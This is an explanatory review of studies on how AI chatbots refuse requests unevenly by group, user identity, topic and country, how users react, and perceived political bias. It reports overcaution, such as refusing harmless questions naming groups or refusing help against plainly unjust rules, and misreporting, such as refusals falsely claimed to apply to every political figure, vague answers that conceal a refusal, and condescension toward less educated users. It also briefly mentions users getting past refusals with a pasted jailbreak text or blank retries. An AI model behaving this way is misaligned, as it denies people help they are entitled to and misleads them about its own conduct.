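Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, compared how well 14 models resisted attempts to make them produce hateful content about 16 minority groups, in English and Portuguese. The rate at which a single model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. The gaps appeared in both languages and were wider in larger models. Brito and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to protect particular groups but not what makes a request harmful in general. If they are right, these models follow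 a separate rule for each group rather than applying one rule unevenly, and the rule is weak for groups that rarely came up in training.

Whether a high refusal rate helps or hurts a group depends on the request. Refusing to write an insult protects the people it is about, but refusing a harmless question about them hinders anyone who wants to discuss or learn about them. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models could refuse a harmless prompt merely because it named a group, and that they gave disabled people weaker protection against hostile requests than they gave well-represented racial and religious groups.

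*VISTA* (2026) audited six models that answer questions about images of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group, so their refusal rates could differ only slightly between groups. The other two refused often and unevenly. Phi-3.5-Vision declined 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people, while Qwen2-VL declined 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people.

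Jokes allow a stricter comparison, because a researcher can swap the teller and the target and keep the same two groups in the request. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 templates asking for a joke by one kind of person about another. Their measure is the gap between the two directions:

gap = | refusal rate (A jokes about B) − refusal rate (B jokes about A) |

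The table gives this gap in percentage points for four pairs.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Disabled and able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black and White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Jewish and atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

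In each pair, the models more often refused jokes by the second group about the first. Claude's 67.5-point gap means that it refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed. These are the widest gaps Kim and colleagues found in each category, so they overstate how differently the models treat a typical pair. Grok 4 was nearly even on most of these pairs, but not on race.

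### Who is asking

Li and colleagues ran an early test of whether refusals depend on the user. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in early 2024. They began each conversation with an invented user's introduction, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. The refusal rates for users who stated a political view were as follows.

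| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative argument | 44% | 76% |
| Request for a liberal argument | 68% | 40% |

If both kinds of request are equally common, the model refuses conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%, so comparing the totals would show almost no difference. But it tends to refuse the two groups different requests. A conservative who asked the model for arguments on both sides would find that it refused liberal ones more often, and a liberal would find the opposite, so each would have good evidence that the model leaned their own way.

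GPT-3.5 still refused some users more than others when they mentioned no politics. It refused women more often than men when they asked for illegal or restricted information, and it refused Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups across all kinds of request. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write the users' introductions, five for each identity, and two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could get significantly different refusal rates for restricted information. They kept only requests that the model refused inconsistently, so the refusal rates don't measure how often it refused ordinary requests.

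Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that a user's education and nationality can affect refusals. They gave three models from the same period multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each after a short description of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise.

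When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined Claude's refusals, they also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. In one case, Claude declined to answer because the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a "small village", although it could answer the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the user descriptions were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

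The requests in these two studies were sensitive or tested knowledge. Haq and Saldías, whose finding on Black and White users raised this question earlier, gave AI systems less reason to refuse. They asked the systems to continue Wikipedia passages on subjects such as religion or politics with one sentence.

Real users rarely start by describing their background, but a chatbot with memory may already have that information. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports the centre's audit of ChatGPT in people's own accounts. In the last four days before the US midterm elections, 160 users in five states had ChatGPT answer the same political questions twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two memory-off answers gave a measure of chance variation. Two AI judges, not told whether memory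 was on, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The extra slant in either direction was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, which few people would notice in a single answer. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers.

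This audit measures slant, whereas Li and colleagues and Haq and Saldías measured refusals, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured both refusals and accuracy. A small slant in current ChatGPT answers therefore can't show whether the large gaps in GPT-3.5's refusals have closed. None of the audits described here includes a comparable test of refusals in real people's accounts, which would be the most direct way to find out.

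### Topics and countries

A single audit also goes out of date. AI models change frequently, and researchers usually can't check how an earlier version would have answered (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to address this problem. It covers 421 social issues, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics. Every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat text from Wikipedia pages on each issue and records which text they refuse to repeat.

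Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time, but they don't claim that one caused the other. A user who got a page on abortion in August and a refusal in September could not have known whether the rule had changed, the model had changed, or the difference was due to chance.

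Governments may also influence what models refuse. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from Chinese companies refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu tested whether the gaps between Chinese and American models arise because the Chinese models are worse or have less text to learn from. The gaps were much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, which general weakness doesn't explain. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The study can't prove that regulation caused the gap, but its results fit China's rules, which require companies to restrict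 political content and have their services assessed before release.

Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. An audit that counted only refusals would record this as an answer, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect it was false.

Models from outside China can be uneven about the same governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study behind the July 2026 reports mentioned at the start, put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five times each, and collected 13,524 responses. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't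 (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material referring to violence | 94% | 92% |

The models gave opinions on restrictive governments as often as on permissive ones, but they were more likely to refuse when a user wanted critical material to use, such as a flyer or limerick, about a restrictive government. The gap varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick, Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% of requests about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones, and Claude Sonnet refused 16% about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, though this estimate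 is imprecise because it rests on only ten places (95% interval 2.75 to 27).

*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, opens with a study's finding that Claude Sonnet always produced protest flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles but never about Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Misleading explanations make this unevenness worse. When Claude refused a flyer about Turkey's president, one response included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." A user in Istanbul could reasonably accept this as an even-handed rule, and would discover it was false only by asking for a flyer about Trump.

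The Board's researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces with extra filters switched off, so people using the companies' apps may see different refusal rates.

None of these audits shows what users perceive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that measuring effects on actual users was outside the scope of their work. The Princeton participants read every answer before sharing it, but the published results don't cover whether they noticed any slant.

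### When a difference may be justified

Li and colleagues found that the oldest users were the least likely to be refused restricted information. That difference is easy to defend, since most people would want a chatbot to be more careful with a 14-year-old than with a 60-year-old. The study also found a gap between women and men, which hardly anyone would defend.

Uneven refusals are harder to judge when the groups face unequal risk. A rich person's joke about the poor may do more damage than a poor person's joke about the rich, and many people judge "punching down" at those with less power more harshly than "punching up". By that standard, the gaps that Kim and colleagues measured are justified. Kim and colleagues argue instead that the models use identity as a substitute for harm, which presumes bad intentions in some people and treats others as weak.

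The audits give some support to Kim and colleagues. If real differences in harm explained the gaps, models should roughly agree about them, but the gap between poor and wealthy people was 67.5 points in one model and 3.8 in another. Disabled people would also be expected to get strong protection, but Al Hasan and Biswas found the reverse. These results are evidence against the models' judgement, but they don't refute the principle, because a model could in theory weigh unequal risks well.

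Risk to the user is a better argument for refusing to write protest flyers. The Oversight Board stresses that its requests came from an address in Australia, where criticising the Thai king is legal, and worries about demonstrators in Brisbane. But the Board began its flyer request by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. Someone handing out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison, so a careful human helper might also hesitate. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer.

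Danger to users can't fully explain the refusals, though. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. And a warning about the law would have protected the user in Bangkok as well as a refusal does, while leaving the decision to the user.

Part of the dispute is about how to state the rule. A rule to refuse insults about group A is uneven by definition, but a rule to refuse text likely to lead to violence is not, even if it leads to more refusals of requests about a group that people often attack. A researcher can test which rule a model seems to follow by asking people who haven't seen the responses to rate the risk of each request.

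In the example of 200 invented pairs, raters might judge the version about group A riskier in 60 pairs and the two versions equally risky in the other 140. If only 2 of the 14 mismatches against group A and 2 of the 4 against group B are among those 140, the imbalance comes entirely from the 60 pairs that differ in risk, and the model may be applying the same rule about harm to both groups. If 11 of the 14 and 2 of the 4 are among the 140, the exact test on those 13 mismatches gives a p-value of about 0.02, and differences in risk don't explain the gap. The method's weakness is that raters, like other people, may disagree along political lines about which groups are in danger.

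### Refusing everyone in defence of a bad rule

A chatbot that refused every request would pass any paired-prompt test, so even-handedness alone can't make refusals fair. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) show that this problem occurs in practice. They used a model to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. Most involved either a plainly indefensible rule, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status, or a user with a compelling reason to break the rule. The rest, used for comparison, involved fair rules.

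Across 18 model configurations, the models refused or deflected 75.4% of requests to get round an indefensible or inapplicable rule, and about 96% of requests to get round a fair one. Some refusals may have had another cause, since helping could require dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that involved no such danger.

Pattison and colleagues accept selective enforcement, where an authority applies a sound rule only to some people, as one reason for breaking a rule. A chatbot that refuses to help anyone evade such a rule treats all its users alike, but the people who need the help are those the authority has singled out.

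A chatbot has only the user's account of a dispute. Pattison and colleagues wrote the facts into each request and kept only cases in which the injustice was obvious, but a real tenant might leave out the landlord's reasons or invent the whole story. That possibility is a reason for some caution, but it does not as easily explain the 56.5% of refusals in which the response addressed whether the rule deserved obedience and still gave no usable help.

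Refusing less across the board doesn't fix this either. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to get round an indefensible or inapplicable rule, the most of any model, but also with 33.5% of requests to get round a fair one.

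## How users react to AI refusals in experiments and conversation logs

People generally dislike it when a chatbot refuses a request, and on average they are more satisfied with a wrong answer than with none. How strongly they react depends on what the chatbot offers instead, the reason it gives, its tone and how often it refuses. Researchers study these reactions by asking people to rate responses in experiments and by using conversation logs to see what users did after a refusal.

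### Five ways to answer a risky request

Joel Wester and colleagues published an early experiment on refusals in 2024, with about 105 participants. Participants found short refusals that gave no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than refusals that gave more information or suggested an alternative. The experiment did not vary people's reasons for making their requests.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that could be innocent or malicious and told 480 participants in the US which motive to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a gift book, or might want material to offend people.

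Each participant used four chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot two requests, one with each motive, and got a full answer to one and some form of refusal to the other. That makes eight responses per person and 3,840 in all. GPT-4o had written the five types of response in advance.

| Response | What the chatbot does |
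|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly, without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related, safer information |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and doesn't mention that it is leaving anything out |
| Full answer | Does what the user asked |

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating it was. All four kinds of refusal scored worse than a full answer, and direct refusals scored worst. Partial answers lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections scored in between, with explained refusals slightly higher, especially on transparency.

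The imagined motive made almost no difference overall. Participants preferred a full answer even when their supposed motive was malicious. They also reacted more negatively when a chatbot rightly refused a malicious request than when it wrongly refused an innocent one, which is surprising if people accept refusals they deserve. But the participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether they stayed in role. Someone told to want offensive jokes may report frustration because they think the role requires it.

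The best predictor of people's ratings was how well the response matched what they had expected. Participants judged this match themselves after seeing the response, so some may have called a refusal unexpected because it annoyed them. If expectations do matter, uneven treatment could affect reactions by changing what users expect, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. A user who has just seen a chatbot write a poem about Biden will expect one about Trump, so a refusal will surprise them more.

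The type of response also predicted what participants thought the chatbot *ought* to have done, even with the motive held constant. People may therefore learn what is appropriate for a chatbot partly from what chatbots do. If so, refusals that offend users now could seem normal in a few years, and users could come to see them as more legitimate even if the rules had not improved.

### The honesty problem with partial answers

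Users may react well to a partial answer because they don't realise that the chatbot has refused anything. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't state a refusal, and they acknowledge that it creates an illusion of cooperation. Yet participants thought these answers were more transparent than direct refusals, which openly decline the request.

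Hiding a refusal puts the user at a disadvantage. Someone who knows that a chatbot has declined can reword the request, complain or look elsewhere. But a nurse who asks which drugs are dangerous to combine and gets only general advice about being careful with medicines may conclude that there is nothing more specific to know.

Vague answers could also hide uneven treatment. If a chatbot answered fully about one group and vaguely about another, the difference would be even harder to notice than the soft refusals that Haq and Saldías recorded.

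In 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions, which also moves away from a choice between answering and refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's aim as meeting the user's underlying need while leaving out harmful details. That resembles a partial answer, but a chatbot can do this without hiding that it has left something out. For example, it could explain how a type of lock works and add that it won't give steps for opening one.

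Zheng and colleagues did not test a partial answer in which the chatbot admitted leaving something out. The closest condition was redirection, which combines an open refusal with some related help, and it scored worse than a partial answer. The admission could explain the difference, but so could the fact that redirections moved further from what the user had asked. Testing a sixth type of response, the partial answer plus one sentence admitting that something was missing, would settle whether the admission was responsible.

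Regular users may value candour more than people rating a single response do. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. One said that refusals disguised as a continuing conversation can feel gentler to newcomers but become "camouflage" over time, because they make it hard to tell what is going on. She had come to prefer blunt refusals, because she could at least tell that something she said had triggered the system's restrictions.

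### When a wrong answer satisfies more than a refusal

Most experiments compare a refusal with a good answer, but sometimes the alternative to a refusal is a bad answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied this situation with 599 people in the US. Each participant read responses to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct, some were deliberately wrong, and, in four of the five groups, some were refusals. Two of those four groups saw two refusals per person and the other two saw four. In each pair, only one group's refusals came with an explanation.

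In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with wrong answers, and least with refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so being fooled doesn't fully explain why they preferred wrong answers to refusals. People seem to value getting an answer partly for its own sake.

Average satisfaction with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows.

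| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 responses | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 responses | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the small rise in the bottom row could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can soften an occasional refusal but can't make up for frequent ones.

Repetition could also explain this result. The chatbot gave only two explanations for refusing, either that it lacked enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw four refusals read each explanation twice, and it may have seemed unconvincing the second time. A company that applies its rules consistently would face the same problem, because similar requests should get similar reasons.

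The dissatisfaction did not spread to the rest of the conversation. Participants who saw no refusals gave their 18 responses an average satisfaction rating of 3.38. If two explained refusals, rated 1.91, had replaced two of those responses and nothing else had changed, the average would have been

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22

The actual average in that group was 3.21. Overall ratings of the chatbot, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, did not differ significantly between the five groups either. People can dislike a refusal without thinking worse of the system that produced it. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher on average than those that refused.

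Refusals also didn't make the chatbot seem more careful. Participants rated its answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, even though a system that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer.

The chatbot attributed all these refusals to missing or conflicting knowledge, never to a rule, and the researchers had left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Users have little reason to feel judged or singled out when a chatbot can't find enough information, so their calm reaction to the system as a whole may not carry over to refusals based on policy.

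### Refusals that pass judgement

A chatbot's refusal on moral grounds conveys a judgment of the request and perhaps of the user. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) examined such refusals using discourse analysis, the close study of how language works in context. The refusals began apologetically but went on to instruct users about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

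The apologies have since almost gone. Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had another model classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, the reasons for refusing were:

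- the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong: 70%
- no reason: 23%
- the company's rules: 6%
- the model's inability: 1%

A moral reason for refusing puts the fault in the request, whereas a policy reason makes the company responsible. This difference matters more if the chatbot treats political sides unevenly. Suppose it refuses to write a joke about one party because its rules exclude political jokes, then writes one about the other party for someone else. The first user will think the company has broken its own rule. If the chatbot had refused because such jokes are disrespectful, that user could conclude that the company considers disrespect acceptable towards their side but wrong towards the other. In the group-value model, the moral refusal is worse because it concerns the user's standing as well as the joke.

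Some of the 200 requests were about violent crime, where few people would object to moral language in a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues are more concerned about requests related to suicide and self-harm, where about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong. They point out that people making these requests may already be full of shame. Neither they nor Zappavigna measured how users reacted.

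Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the users had received a refusal. One described the shame of being told that a subject was inappropriate. Another had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side, and he found advice to see a doctor infantilising because he already knew that he could.

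A third user, who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide, was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer when it told her that it couldn't break curses. She found such responses insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks". An irrelevant and dismissive refusal was enough to suggest cultural bias to her. She may have been right, but her account doesn't compare the refusal with how the chatbot treats other religious traditions.

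These interviews can't show how common such reactions are. In the survey, users rated the effects of example refusals at 3.64 on a seven-point scale and professionals rated them at 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, even though Tang and colleagues had drawn the examples mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. The interviewees also relied on chatbots for emotional support, so a refusal affected them more than it would affect someone with a trivial request.

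Several users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, which would give them a form of voice. They also preferred refusals that were explained by the system's limits. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a subject. That wording spares the user's feelings, but it is untrue if the company has decided that the app shouldn't discuss the subject.

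### Votes between two chatbots

Chatbot Arena gives companies another incentive to use such wording. Users of the site type a request, read responses from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information.

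| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won less than a quarter as often as ordinary answers. The gap is smaller if a tie counts as half a win. Ordinary answers then score 51.5%, technical refusals 35.5% and ethical refusals 28.5%. Many of the ties probably occurred when both models refused. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

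Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced a response's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21, after controlling for factors such as the models involved and response length. Users may find ethical refusals patronising, as Pasch suggests. They may also resent a model's makers if they believe the model could have answered had it been allowed to, whereas they have nobody to resent when it lacks the ability.

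Chatbot Arena also offers evidence on how users react when a model admits to limits. In Pasch's analysis, responses that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of comparisons with ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The two groups of responses answered different requests, and most of those that raised a concern gave more help than a partial answer would. Still, users don't seem to object much to an open warning if help comes with it.

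Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones, as did those that stayed closer to the subject of the request. Refusals of plainly risky requests also did better. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful text, flagged 30% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for refusals of unflagged requests. This fits the idea of bounded authority, that people accept control in some areas and resent it in others. But the other model in the comparison is also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, which would reduce losses even if users' attitudes were the same.

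A user can vote for the other response because they want the poem and still think that the company whose model refused was entitled to decline. The website also shows the refusal next to another model's attempt at the same request. The research on fairness judgements described earlier suggests that people who can see what else was on offer may give less weight to a polite explanation. Most chatbot users see only the refusal, so these figures probably overstate the penalty in ordinary use.

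### Using chance to isolate the effect of a refusal

Simply comparing conversations with and without a refusal can mislead researchers about a refusal's effect in ordinary use, because chatbots refuse some kinds of request more than others, and people who send those requests may behave differently even without a refusal. In this invented example, a chatbot receives 100 copies of a risky request and 100 copies of a mild one. "Continued" means the user sent another message.

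| | Refused | Of whom continued | Answered | Of whom continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky request | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild request | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Both | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 54 (54%) |

For each request, users were 10 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. The difference in the bottom row is 28 points. The extra 18 points arise because most refusals were of the risky request, whose senders were less likely to continue whether or not they were refused.

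Comparing copies of the same request works because a language model's response depends partly on chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness as a natural experiment, in which something other than a researcher assigns people to treatments more or less at random. One request, which appeared word for word in ten of the logged conversations, asked GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once, so the difference can't be due to the request.

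Exact copies are too rare to supply the whole analysis, so Kireyev also used similar requests. The method has four main steps:

1. Keep conversations whose first message shows some sign of risk, according to OpenAI's moderation tool.
2. Have another model label the first response as a refusal or not.
3. Convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that a computer can find similar ones.
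4. Estimate from similar requests how often users would have continued if the model had answered, and compare this with how often they did continue after the refusal.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Of the 19 combinations of a model and a set of conversations, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. The correction often made a large difference. For Koala 13B, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

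Seven cells showed a clear loss. The last two columns below follow approximately from Kireyev's figures.

| Model and conversations | Change in continuing, in points (95% interval) | If answered | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 28% | 14% |
| Vicuna 33B | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 30% | 18% |
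| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 18% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 30% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, riskier conversations | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 10% | 7% |

In these cells, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by about a quarter to a half. Most users would have stopped after one response anyway, so even halving that share affects only a minority of them. The two GPT-4o results differ, which shows that the loss depends on who is using the chatbot and what for.

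The other six cells showed no clear effect, for different reasons. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3. This is weak evidence that refusals did no harm, because only about 2% of users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that rate. For GPT-4o mini in riskier conversations, the interval ran from −11.5 to 1.8, which is consistent with either a large drop or none.

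The method assumes that among requests with the same content, refusals are random. But a model might react to an unmeasured feature of writing style, and people who write in that style might also be quicker to leave. In six of the 13 cells, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, but other results are less robust. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and both collections come from free research sites whose users were often enthusiasts or testers.

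Kireyev found some evidence that the wording of a refusal matters. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals made users less likely to continue by 16.6 points, and long ones by 9.6. The intervals overlap, so the difference isn't conclusive, but it agrees with Pasch's finding on length.

### Staying, leaving and trying again

A user who continues after a refusal hasn't necessarily accepted it. Kireyev used a model to classify the user's next message in every conversation that continued after a refusal, and in a sample of conversations that continued after an answer. The results below exclude blank messages.

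| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get round the restrictions | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |

In the first row, people who received an answer are usually asking for changes to it, while people who were refused are still trying to get one. So about 78% of the refused users who stayed and wrote something were still seeking what the model had refused.

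The 13 cells contain 22,242 refusals, and the conversation continued after only 3,046 of them. Out of every 100 refusals, about 86 ended the conversation, 9 led to another attempt at the same request, 2 led to a blank message, and only about 1 led to a new subject. A change of subject is the clearest sign in the logs that a user has let a refusal stand and moved on.

Some of the 86 may have accepted the refusal too, but leaving a conversation doesn't always mean giving up. In one pair of conversations, a user pasted in the same text both times, meant to trick GPT-3.5 Turbo into ignoring its restrictions. The user left the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. Under this method, the refusal counts as having lost the company a continuing user, although the user was still using the model and trying to get around its restrictions.

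GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model in the 13 cells whose users seemed noticeably more likely to continue after a refusal, by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Of the messages that followed its refusals, 41% were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, it often produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, so a group of persistent users probably explains most of the increase.

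Reactance could explain this persistence, but so could the fact that retrying often worked. Neither explanation requires users to think the company had no right to refuse. Kireyev argues that because so many of the users who stay are retrying, the measured losses understate how much a refusal reduces satisfied use. That is a reasonable point about satisfaction, but continued use is an ambiguous measure of acceptance or perceived legitimacy, because users can stay to fight a refusal they reject or leave after one they accept.

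### Reactions to uneven refusals

None of these studies varies how a chatbot treats different groups. The experiments change the wording or frequency of refusals, Chatbot Arena compares different models, and Kireyev compares refusals with answers. A user who resents a refusal because the other side got an answer would look the same in these data as one who is only annoyed at not getting what they asked for.

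Kireyev's use of chance could be adapted to separate the two. Some people test a chatbot by asking for a poem about one politician and then another. With a model like the coin-flipping chatbot described earlier, some users will get only the first poem. A researcher could compare them with users who got a poem about something unrelated, such as a cat, and were then refused the poem about the second politician. Both groups would have one poem and one refusal, but only the first group would have reason to suspect political bias.

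If the first group complained more or left more often, the apparent unevenness would be a likely cause. But the difference could also come from the users themselves, because people who set out to test a chatbot for bias differ from people who want a poem about a cat. Researchers could avoid that problem by running an experiment in which they assign the requests. They could also ask participants whether they thought the chatbot was biased, which logs show only if users mention it.

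## Experiments and surveys on perceived bias in chatbots

Americans of both parties tend to think that chatbots' political answers lean left, and a chatbot is less persuasive to people who have been told it is biased against their party. It is much less clear whether believing a chatbot is biased also makes people reject its refusals, because nearly all the research on perceived bias is about which side a chatbot's answers favour.

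### How Republicans and Democrats rate the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of perceived slant in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans the answers without saying which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

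Participants compared answers to the same question and said whether they were slanted, and in which direction. The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model, a method Hall explains in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. However, an average near zero can conceal disagreement about the direction of bias. Suppose ten people rate an answer −1 for left, 0 for neutral or +1 for right (an invented scale). Ten zeros average 0, but so do five −1s and five +1s, even though everyone in the second case sees bias. It is therefore worth looking at each party separately.

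Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in the models of seven of the eight companies. Democrats therefore saw a slant toward their own side, whereas the hostile media research might suggest that people only see bias against it.

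OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which seemed the least. The researchers later repeated the ratings with the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok was rated furthest to the left, although Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, has vowed to make it politically neutral. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. When asked whether the US should abolish the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided. These answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance". People thought they were less slanted and better, and were more willing to trust them and to consider using the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly.

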